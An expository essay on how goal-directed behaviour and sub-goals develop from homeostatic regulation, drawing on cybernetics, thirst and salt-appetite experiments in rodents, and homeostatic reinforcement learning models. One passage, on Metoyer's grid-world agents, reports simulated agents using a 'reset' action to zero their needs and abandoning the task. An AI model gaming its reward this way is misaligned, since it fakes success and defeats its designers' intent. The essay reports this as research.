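# How goals and sub-goals arise in systems that regulate themselves and plan

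## From correcting errors to pursuing goals

In homeostasis, a system keeps an internal quantity, such as temperature or salt level, near a fixed value, called the set point, by correcting deviations from it. Living bodies, refrigerators and autopilots all regulate themselves this way. Animals also do things that look quite unlike regulation, such as drinking before they are short of water, taking detours, and working for benefits that come much later. Physiologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain how such behaviour develops from error correction, and at what stage it makes sense to say that a system has a goal.

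Philosophers have long looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal without reaching a consensus, as Lee and McShea note in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020). The least demanding workable definition comes from control engineering, where a goal is a state that a system, such as a thermostat, works to reach and to restore after a disturbance.

### The thermostat

*The Road to Wanting*, an online essay that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one of the simplest kinds of thermostat. Its sensor is a pair of thin metal strips welded together. The strips expand by different amounts as they warm, which makes the pair bend. At its 70°F curvature, the pair trips a switch for the heater, and at its 74°F curvature, it trips one for the air conditioner. Between those temperatures it does nothing. The device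 contains no number that represents the temperature.

The arrangement works by negative feedback: the heater changes the air, the air changes the strip, and the strip changes the heater, always in the direction that shrinks the error. Positive feedback would enlarge the error, for example by switching on the air conditioner in a cold room. The loop can correct for an open window or a cold night without any information about the cause.

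A thermostat copes badly with a broken sensor. If its strip sticks at the position for 67°F, the heater keeps running, and nothing in the device registers that the strip hasn't moved after hours of heating. According to the essay, the thermostat does not predict what will happen if it switches on the heater, search among possible actions for one with a preferred result, or learn from what happens. The engineer who chose the parts did the predicting. The engineer's goal was to keep the people in the house warm, but the thermostat tracks the bend of the strip as a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one that matters. When the strip sticks, its bend no longer reflects how warm the house is.

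### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow built a general account of purpose on this engineering idea. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but in *The Birth of Cybernetics* Pickering credits it with turning Wiener's attention to systems that act to close the gap between a current state and a target.

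"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches some definite relation in space or time to another thing. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final condition. In the paper's example of feedback, a person lifting a glass of water selects the purpose but issues no commands to particular muscles, and signals about the remaining error steer the hand. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, the hand overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again, in growing swings, until the water spills. The paper notes that a machine with poorly damped feedback fails in the same way.

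In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a machine that corrected its own wiring as well as its output. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet that currents from the other units could move. When a magnet moved outside its permitted range, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections at random, and kept changing them until the whole machine settled. The homeostat found workable settings by trial and error, without predicting which would work.

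Regulation without foresight can produce and repair a large-scale pattern when an outside process shapes it. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023), a study from Michael Levin's group at Tufts University, simulated a sheet of cells that each had to keep its energy above zero. Identical small neural networks in the cells controlled which signalling molecules passed to their neighbours. An evolutionary algorithm bred these networks over 250 generations, and the cells arranged themselves into three coloured stripes, matching about 94 per cent of the target pattern across 20 runs. When the researchers recoloured two columns of the red stripe, the tissue repaired it within ten steps, but when they recoloured the whole stripe, the tissue died. Selection rewarded the pattern directly, since fitness was the percentage of cells in the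 correct state, and each cell's energy supply depended on how closely its stripe matched the target. The body-wide goal therefore did not arise from metabolic set points alone. The repair is the more interesting result because selection did not reward recovery from damage.

### Acting before the error

Drinking shows how regulation changes as an animal gains abilities. The simplest animal would drink when its blood became too concentrated and stop when the concentration returned to normal. Physiologists call this feedback regulation. *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality* (Kim, Madara and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with feedforward regulation, which begins when the body anticipates a disturbance, before detecting it.

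Thirst responds to the current state of the blood and also anticipates how drinking and eating will change it. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from neurons in the mouse subfornical organ, a small brain region that monitors the blood. A night without water made these neurons active. When the mice could drink again, the activity began to fall at the first lick, and they stopped drinking when it reached its baseline. Even after five minutes, their blood had not measurably changed. Eating raised the activity before the food had made the blood more concentrated.

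The forecast relies on a proxy, mainly signals from the mouth. Strong salt solution reduced the neurons' activity as fast as water did, and it rose again only after about a minute. Cold, dry metal in the mouth also reduced their activity.

Anticipation can also follow a daily schedule. Mice drink more just before they sleep, even though they have no physiological need to. *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep* (2016) reports that animals denied this extra water were significantly dehydrated near the end of the sleep period. The signal to drink comes from the brain's daily clock, which connects to thirst neurons, so a mouse need not imagine waking up thirsty. Natural selection produced this connection before the mouse was born, much as the engineer designed the thermostat's response in advance.

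### Learning what is worth approaching

An animal with built-in anticipation still has to learn where the water is. Clark Hull, an American psychologist whose main statement of drive theory also appeared in 1943, proposed that a bodily need produces a drive, and that a fall in the drive strengthens whatever responses came just before it. A thirsty rat that turns right and drinks becomes more likely to turn right again.

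Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, works on a related principle. Reward is the signal that the learner is trained to increase. In homeostatic models it is the fall in drive that an outcome causes, where drive is a number measuring the distance of the internal state from its set points. Many such learners also keep a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to be expected from each situation. A standard rule for updating it is:

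V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for situation s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the situation that followed. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the reward the learner got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

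Suppose an animal walks from a hill through reeds to a pool, where drinking brings a reward of 1, and suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all values start at zero. The first trip raises only the value of the pool, to 0.5. On the second trip the reeds gain a value of 0.225, because they lead to the pool, which already has value. On the third the hill gains about 0.1. With enough trips the values of the pool, reeds and hill approach 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The animal can then reach the pool by moving towards higher values, so it heads for the reeds even though they don't relieve thirst. In the brain, too, cues take on some of the significance of what they predict. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes dopamine signals in thirsty mice both to water and to a touch on the whiskers that announces it, though it describes the path from thirst to these signals as only partly understood.

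### A model of the world, and planning with it

A value records how good a situation has been, but not what is in it. In the 1940s Spence and Lippitt, psychologists at the University of Iowa, ran an experiment that shows the difference. They let rats run a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and after each run they went back to a cage with other animals. Over seven days they made equal numbers of trips to each side. Then the experimenters made some rats thirsty and others hungry. On the first trial, the thirsty rats went right and the hungry rats went left more often than chance would explain. Neither arm had relieved a need during training, so Hull's principle does not explain the preference. The rats had apparently remembered where the water and food were.

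Such a store is a simple world model, a learned or built-in predictor of what follows from an action. A system plans by using this model to compare the predicted consequences of different actions before it takes any of them. If a fallen tree blocks the path through the reeds, an animal that has only learned a sequence of turns must start its trials again, while one with a model can join parts of other paths into a route it has never walked. *The Road to Wanting* compares a driver who has memorised turns with one who has learned the street map, and argues that the evolutionary benefits of even a little planning would have outweighed the effort. That effort can be large, since three choices at each of ten junctions give 59,049 routes to compare.

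Planners therefore often aim at a nearer sub-goal, an intermediate state that leads to a further goal, such as the ridge from which all the good paths lead down. The animal wants the ridge as a means of reaching the water. Relative to the ridge, it wants the water for its own sake, but water is in turn a means of keeping the blood near its set point. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as nested in this way, with means–end relations that run from the simplest movements up to the system's maintenance of itself.

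A practical way to tell a means from an end is to remove the further goal and see whether the system still pursues the nearer one. A planner that recalculates will stop climbing the ridge once it is no longer thirsty or the pool has dried up. A learner guided by stored values may keep climbing even after the original purpose is gone, because the ridge keeps its value until new, unrewarded climbs lower it.

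### Tests, and a doubt about them

The oldest of several tests for goal-directed behaviour is whether a system reaches the same end by different routes. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, divides this into persistence, which is returning to course after an error, and plasticity, which is reaching the end from different starting points. The test is undemanding enough that thermostats and torpedoes pass it, as do foraging animals.

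A stricter test changes the value of the outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and then, away from the lever, came to associate that reward with nausea. When they returned to the lever, animals that had had only moderate training pressed less. Pressing no longer produced the reward, so they could not learn afresh that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they knew about the reward. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that long practice can turn such an action into a habit, which an animal performs without the goal in memory. Habits continue even when the outcome has lost its value. In a gentler version of the test, reported in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had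 45 minutes to fill up on one of two flavours of a nutritional drink. Mice with limited training then pressed less for the flavour they had just had.

The third test intervenes on the internal state thought to hold the goal. This can be done by turning a thermostat's dial or, in the case of thirst, by using light to switch neurons on and off. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice licked a water spout an average of 508 times while their thirst neurons were stimulated, compared with 3 times for control animals. When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced the same type of neuron, dehydrated mice stopped drinking. These results identify a cause of drinking but do not establish that the neurons contain anything like a picture of water. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* therefore calls for interventions that distinguish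 mechanisms that store and stabilise goal information from systems that merely appear to have goals.

Some philosophers think this search is misconceived. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. They draw on Daniel Dennett, for whom a goal is part of a useful way of predicting a system's behaviour. One of their arguments is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail: a mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Another concerns goals that are out of reach. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering scores as well as any search for it. Examining a system's internal mechanisms may not settle the matter, since different mechanisms can serve the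 same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

The classifier result is weaker than the argument about detail, because a failure to read a goal from raw weights leaves open whether another analysis, or an intervention, would find it. Some descriptions of a goal are also better than others, and an experiment can show this when they predict different results. "The rat presses from habit" and "the rat presses for the food" predict different behaviour after the food has made the rat ill. But experiments only separate the descriptions that someone thought to compare. A mouse that drinks might be pursuing water, a cool wet mouth or the right concentration of blood, and researchers could not tell which until they offered it salt solution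 and cold metal.

### What counts as a new goal

Claims that an animal or a machine pursued a goal it had "not experienced before" need the same care, because the phrase can mean three things.

An animal may seek an outcome it has never enjoyed, and has perhaps found worthless or unpleasant, once its own condition changes. Rats, for example, have sought a salt they had only known as disgusting. To do this, an animal must remember the outcome and work out its current value, because the value it learned earlier would lead it to ignore or avoid the outcome.

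An animal raised with plenty of water may never have felt thirsty, but it can still become thirsty in its first drought because the mechanism is innate. Sodium appetite is also innate. *Parallels and Overlap* reports that animals that have never come across a strong sodium solution drink it eagerly as soon as their bodies run short of sodium.

A system may aim for a state it has never been in, such as the far side of a valley that an animal has only seen from a hill. A world model allows a planner to represent such a state and find a way to reach it. But aiming for a new state is not, alone, good evidence of planning. If someone sets a thermostat to a temperature the house has never had, the heater will still bring the house to it.

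## Simulated agents rewarded for returning to balance

Hull's drive theory explained why a thirsty rat repeats the turn that led to water, but not why an animal would act before it was short of anything. Some animals also temporarily push their bodies away from balance because this leaves them better off later. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) recast the theory as a reinforcement learning problem to account for such behaviour. The designer of a reinforcement learner usually decides what counts as reward. In this model, reward comes from the state of the learner's own body, and the learner has to find out which actions in the outside world produce it.

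### Drive and reward

The model describes the body by a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N), which might stand for glucose level, temperature and the concentration of the blood. A second list, H*, holds the set point of each. The drive is a distance between the two:

D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

To compute it, one raises each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root of the sum. An outcome such as a mouthful of food changes the internal state by an amount K, and the reward is the fall in drive that results:

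r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If the outcome raises the drive, the reward is negative and acts as a punishment. With m = n = 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The 2014 paper misprints this case as m = n = 1, which would add up the deviations instead. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), gives the correct values.

Keramati and Gutkin recommend exponents n > m > 1. The examples below use n = 4 and m = 2 for an animal that needs only food and water.

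| Shortage before eating | Food given | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food 3, water 1 | 1 | 9.06 | 4.12 | 4.9 |
| food 1, water 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| food 3, water 3 | 1 | 12.73 | 9.85 | 2.9 |
| food 1, water 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −3.0 |

The same unit of food is about twelve times as rewarding to an animal short of three units as to one short of one. Thirst makes food less rewarding. When the water shortage rises from 1 to 3, the reward for the hungrier animal drops from 4.9 to 2.9. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus. In the last row, too much food is a punishment because the animal ends up further above its set point than it was below it.

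Larger meals are therefore more rewarding only up to a point. An animal short of three units of food, with no other need, gets a reward of 5 from one unit, 8 from two, 9 from three, 8 from four and 0 from six. Earlier models multiplied the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation, so the reward kept rising in a straight line. Because each extra unit adds less reward than the last, the agent is also cautious. One certain unit is worth 5 to this animal, while a coin toss between two units and nothing is worth 4 on average. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same average amount of food, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

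These effects depend on the exponents. With straight-line distance and a single need, one unit of food is worth exactly 1 however hungry the animal is, provided it doesn't overshoot. With n = 2 and m = 1, each need adds a separate term, and thirst has no effect on the value of food. Whoever picks the exponents therefore decides, before the agent learns anything, how the needs compete. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that in animals, both the exponents and the set points result from evolution.

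### Why collecting reward keeps the body near its set point

The main result of the 2014 paper is that an agent that maximises this kind of reward also minimises its deviation from the set point. The proof takes one line of algebra. Each reward is the difference between one drive and the next, so every drive after the first appears twice in the discounted sum, once with a minus sign and once, a step later and multiplied by a further γ, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives:

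r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) [ D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + … ]

The agent cannot change D(H₀), the drive it starts with. If γ is below 1, it can increase its total reward only by shrinking the sum in square brackets, which is the discounted sum of later deviations. The same policy therefore maximizes total reward and minimizes that sum.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and two routes lead from a drive of 4 down to 0. On the direct route, the drive goes 4, 2, 0, and the agent earns 3.8. On the other, it goes 4, 6, 3, 0, and the agent earns about 3.1. If γ were 1, the agent would earn exactly 4 on either route, because the later fall in drive would offset the rise. An agent that doesn't discount would therefore earn the same total even if it nearly starved before eating.

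Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount future rewards. Their algebra doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Discounting is necessary in their model because it rewards changes in drive. An agent punished at every moment in proportion to its current drive would avoid long periods of hunger without discounting.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how an outcome will affect its body, but an animal has to estimate this, largely from taste. A reviewer for eLife, which published the paper, objected that obesity and drug-taking plainly violate homeostasis. The theory can treat such cases as estimation errors, but reward and stability are no longer equivalent for an agent that makes them. The model also assumes that the agent can read its internal state exactly. *Homeostasis after injury*, a model from January 2026, drops that assumption and has the agent infer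 its body's condition from noisy signals.

Another simplification in the 2014 model matters more for behaviour. The internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so the agent could reach its set point and never act again, as Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. In their version, the internal state runs down all the time, so the agent always has a reason to act, much as the weather keeps a thermostat working. Exhaustion also forces the agent to rest. They show that the equivalence still holds when time is continuous.

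### Warming up before the cold

Keramati and Gutkin used a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham to test whether the theory could explain anticipation. The experimenters injected animals with ethanol, which cools the body, every day after the same cue. On the first day the animals' temperature fell well below normal, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had evidently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

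In the simulation, an agent that observed the cue could either start a warming response or do nothing. The ethanol followed an hour later in both cases. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming first pushed the temperature off its set point, which counted as punishment, but it offset much of the cooling that followed, so doing nothing led to the larger punishment. On average across 500 simulated agents, the agents chose warming more often as training went on, and the temperature dropped less. When the researchers left out the ethanol, the trained response raised the temperature above the set point, as in the animals.

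The researchers supplied the set point, the warming response and the course it took, and the agents learned from experience when to use the response. In the mouse that drinks before sleep, by contrast, natural selection had already fixed the timing. Each agent stored only a value for taking an action when a cue was present. It did not represent the warm state as a target, or the coming cold, although being warm before the injection looks like a sub-goal because the agent moves away from its set point now for the sake of balance later.

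Responding early is worthwhile whenever it causes less deviation than it prevents. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues illustrates this with a simulated animal that hears a bell before each exposure to cold. The animal learned to shiver at the bell but not before it, and its temperature settled at about 35.5 degrees. The review also gives an example of interacting needs. A fever moves temperature away from its set point but helps the body clear an infection, so a policy that minimises long-run deviation may include fever.

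Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can learn to press a lever for warmth when they notice a cue that predicts cold. This is one of the predictions that would separate their account from its rivals. A competing theory, allostasis, holds that the body adjusts its set points to meet predicted demands, and it treats anticipatory responses as reflexes. Lever-pressing is an arbitrary action, so an animal that used it this way would have learned a new way to keep warm.

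The other prediction is that a reward smaller than expected will trigger a burst of lever presses. In the simulation, each press delivered 1 gram for an hour and then only 0.125 grams. A plain feedback system waits for the level to fall below the set point and then presses at a faster, steady rate. The learner waited as long as it usually did after a full gram, received an eighth of what it expected, and pressed several times in a burst before settling down. Experimenters could look for this burst in animals.

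### Avoiding extremes without visiting them

Learning by trial can be dangerous for an animal, which cannot safely find out that a temperature of 45°C is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin tested their agents with a single internal quantity that an action could raise or lower by one unit. The set point was 0, and the agents started at 30 with no information about which direction was better.

Such an agent moves at random at first. Before it has learned anything, the chance of making ten moves in a row in the same direction is about one in a thousand, so it nearly always turns back before it gets far. Each step away from the set point raises the drive, which punishes the agent and lowers the value of that step, so the agent is less likely to take it when it returns to the same state. One agent made a million moves without getting further than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents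 that made 1,500 moves each, the average state converged on the set point, and the largest deviation was 61. The agents also stayed within bounds when they started at the set point, explored at a different rate, had different exponents in their drive function, or did not discount future rewards.

These agents had learned to turn around in the milder states that lead to extreme ones. They had no stored value for states they had never been in, so it would be misleading to say they had learned that extreme states are dangerous. Turning around in milder states works only if danger increases gradually, because an agent would get no warning if one action could take its body straight from a safe state to a fatal one. The drive function also does not specify the fatal limit. If that limit had been 50 units from the set point, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have crossed it.

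### Bodies that had to move to eat

The agents of 2014 chose between a few actions that directly affected the body, whereas most animals have to travel to their food. Yoshida (2018) rewarded agents based on their internal state, and they learned to eat food and avoid poison, in some environments from visual input. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways of turning drive into reward and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best. In 2024 the same group reported that simulated bodies trained for homeostasis had learned to move about. According to the 2025 review, a hungry body cannot restore itself without moving, so the agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of having to find food.

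In a companion study, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints in a walled arena. The arena held ten red and ten blue balls of food, with each colour supplying a different nutrient. In the basic version, a ball lasted the animal about 33 seconds, and an animal that started at its set point and ate nothing would starve in about five and a half minutes. Eating too much was also fatal. Twenty times a second, a neural network received the positions of the joints, the distances to the nearest balls in each direction and the two nutrient levels, and determined how hard to turn each joint.

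The reward had no term for walking, for speed or for getting closer to a ball. The animals had to learn which joint movements would carry them to food and which colour of food relieved each shortage, so walking became a new means and the balls of food became new things to approach. The designers made learning easier by subtracting small penalties for tilting away from an upright posture and for using the motors, and by giving the animal sensors that reported food by colour. The training method, a widely used algorithm called PPO, adjusts the network by trial and error without building a world model, so the foraging needn't have involved any planning.

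The study mainly examined how the simulated animals handled conflicting needs. In nature, an animal that can find only one unbalanced food must eat too much of one nutrient or too little of the other, and species compromise differently. Yoshida and colleagues kept the reward the same, changed the simulated metabolism, and reproduced three patterns that biologists had described. In one version, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. In another, the body held one nutrient constant, which removed it from the drive. These compromises follow quite directly from the metabolism the researchers wrote, so they reveal less about learning than the walking does.

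Also in 2024, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi reported a physical robot trained by the same principle. The 2025 review offers it as evidence that the method can work outside simulation. A robot has real quantities to regulate, such as its battery charge, but an engineer still has to decide which of them count as needs and what their set points are.

Foraging can look like planning when food is far apart. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), a conference abstract, describes simulated agents that were penalized for moving as well as for homeostatic error. When resources were sparse, the agents showed strategies such as stocking up. The researchers computed the best policy directly for agents on a line and used an evolutionary algorithm to shape neural networks for agents on a plane. The agents may not have looked ahead themselves, because the planning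 could have happened while their policies were being computed or evolved.

An agent that senses its own needs might also keep learning after training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a trained network often no longer receives the reward, but a homeostatic agent can still tell how well it is doing from changes in its internal state. Yoshida (2025) proposed that a network with a memory of recent steps could learn to use these changes, and designed a test in which the agent chooses between options whose effects on its body change over time. If this works, the agent could find new food sources without a designer restarting its training, although its needs would stay the same.

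### A separate learner for each need

All of these agents learned from a single number that combined their needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) instead tried giving each need its own learner. Their grid world had four resources, each concentrated at a different corner of a square, and the agent could see only the nine cells around it. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell a little with every step, so an agent that stayed in one corner would run short of the other three resources.

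One version of the agent used a single network, rewarded by the combined drive with n = 4 and m = 2. The other used four smaller networks with about the same total number of adjustable parameters, each rewarded only for its own need. At every step, each of these networks scored the four possible moves, and the agent took the move with the highest total score.

The single network needed a long period of random movement at the start to do well. The divided agent needed almost none to match or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need produces exploration that helps the agent meet the others. When the network for water takes the agent to water, the network for food gets data from a place it would not have led the agent to. This exploration resulted from the four networks competing to control one body, although neither the agent nor any of its networks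 had exploration as a goal.

Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, a value the agent had never experienced. The divided agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. The shared drive formula may account for part of this difference, because a need stuck 15 units from its set point dominates the sum and leaves little reward for meeting the others. With these exponents, the reward for reducing a food shortage from three units to two falls from 5 to about 0.14. The food network in the divided agent would still receive the full 5. A different way of combining the needs might therefore have prevented the single network's failure.

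The group's later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to more environments. Divided agents again explored without added randomness and coped with changes in the world, and they still maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs grew. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, a proposal from November 2026, describes a way to settle disagreements between needs other than adding up scores. Each need has a population of simulated neurons that becomes more active as the need grows, sustains its own activity and suppresses the other populations, so one need tends to take control at a time.

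### Needs that a designer invents

Keramati and Gutkin left open how their theory could cover rewards such as novelty or company, for which the body has no obvious regulated quantity. The designer of an artificial agent can avoid this problem by declaring a need. Metoyer (2026) did this in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agents needed to see new views, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with every step, and the drive was the sum of the squared needs. Reaching the goal brought a separate reward of up to 1.

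In one comparison, all 20 agents with slowly growing needs learned the task, against 11 of 20 that were rewarded only for reaching the goal. Agents whose needs never grew back learned just as fast as those with slowly growing needs, with a median of about 283,000 steps to their first solution compared with 312,000. The benefit therefore came from the rewards for handling the key and the door, sub-goals that Metoyer had already picked out, and regulation added nothing. When the need for new views was the only one left, 11 of 20 agents solved the task if that need grew slowly and none did if it grew faster, compared with 17 of 20 agents given a standard bonus for novelty instead.

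When the needs grew much faster, most agents stopped solving the task and repeatedly picked up the key. At one such rate, 18 of 20 agents did this. Doing so kept the need to pick things up low, but the other two needs climbed towards their maximum and the agents lost reward overall.

Limiting the total reward did not keep simulated agents on task when they were given a way to cheat. Under the theorem, the rewards can never add up to more than the drive at the start, whatever the agent does, because they come only from falls in drive. Here that limit was 0.75. Metoyer tested whether agents would still cheat by adding an action that set all three needs to zero. Agents with the action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 runs without it.

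The agents would have earned more by completing the task. Routes that used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal earned at least 1.46 in total, about twice what the agents earned. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which these agents never found. When needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random would, and most of their other behaviour stayed close to random. Because their needs were always low, picking up the key or opening the door brought little relief, which was probably too weak a signal to learn from. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the reset raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 20 to 3 in 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20.

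## Rats that sought a salt they had only known as disgusting

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn what an outcome is worth by experiencing it. An agent that had only received salt when its body held plenty would learn to avoid it, and would not learn from a later shortage alone that salt had become worth having. Rats can revalue salt without tasting it again. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) induced a salt shortage in rats for the first time in their lives, and the rats immediately approached a signal for a salt solution that had always disgusted them.

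### The lever and the salt

The behavioural test used 12 female rats. Rats will not usually drink very strong salt water, so each had a tube that delivered fluid straight into its mouth. A metal lever would come out of the wall with a sound and stay out for eight seconds, and then the rat received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, which has about as much sodium chloride as the Dead Sea and three times as much as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect, so the training was Pavlovian, meaning that the animal learns what a signal predicts, rather than instrumental, where it has to do something to get the outcome.

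During training the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide, which makes the body excrete sodium, and deoxycorticosterone, which acts like a hormone the body releases when sodium runs low. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of sodium before. The next day the levers appeared again, but no fluid followed.

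The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it. One rat went to the slot before the lever had appeared. Robinson and Berridge scored the videos in slow motion, counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting avoidance. The score for the salt lever went from negative to positive on that first presentation.

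The sugar lever attracted the rats about as much as before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Both levers should have become more attractive if the drugs had simply excited the rats. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may also have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever can be attractive.

Later that day the salt solution followed the lever again. The rats now stuck out their tongues and licked their paws 40 times as often as before. Rats do this when something tastes good. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. After five days with free access to salt, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

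The lever was not salty, and nibbling it did not relieve the rats' sodium shortage. The experiment therefore shows that a signal's attraction can change suddenly, but it does not show that the rats planned to obtain salt. Older studies come closer to showing such a plan. Rats short of sodium have returned to places where they once received salt, and have worked a lever that used to deliver it. Kenyan elephants that chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave also reportedly followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain later.

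In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active. Rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium had 1,700 per cent more Fos than control rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and over 450 per cent more in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage without the lever raised Fos less and in fewer regions. The percentages are rough because the 21 rats were split into four groups. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically reliable, and Fos does not show what the active neurons were computing.

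In an earlier experiment, described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), rats learned to expect strong salt after one tone and sugar after another. Electrical recordings showed that neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, at first fired strongly only to the sugar tone. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt again. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) points out that a tone has no location to approach, so the firing was not a by-product of moving towards a lever.

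### Why one stored value is not enough

A learner that keeps a single value for each cue would have behaved differently. Suppose training has given the salt lever a value of −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the lever first appears after the injections, its value is still −1, so the learner retreats. No fluid follows, so the update rule uses a reward of 0 and raises the value to −0.9, then to −0.81 after the next presentation. However often the lever appears alone, its value approaches zero but never becomes positive.

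Faster learning would not solve the problem, because the number also leaves out which outcome the lever predicts. Imagine a fourth lever that came before a bitter fluid as unpleasant as the salt. This lever and the salt lever would both have a value of −1. A shortage of sodium ought to raise only the salt lever's value, but the two numbers don't distinguish the levers. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rat's brain must predict what the outcome is, in this case saltiness, as well as how good or bad it has been.

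Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, reject the alternative of treating the state of the body as part of the situation, with separate values for "lever, with plenty of sodium" and "lever, short of sodium". Such a learner would never have met the lever while short of sodium, so it could not have learned that the lever was now good. It would need to taste the salt several times in the new state, which Robinson and Berridge's design ruled out.

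### Rats that had to taste first

Rats do not always revalue an outcome so readily. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water should now have been the better reward.

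Before this training, other rats had extra sessions with no lever or chain, in which they occasionally received sugar water and pellets. Rats that were hungry in these sessions later behaved like the first group, but those that had been thirsty went on to press the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Apparently, they had needed to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

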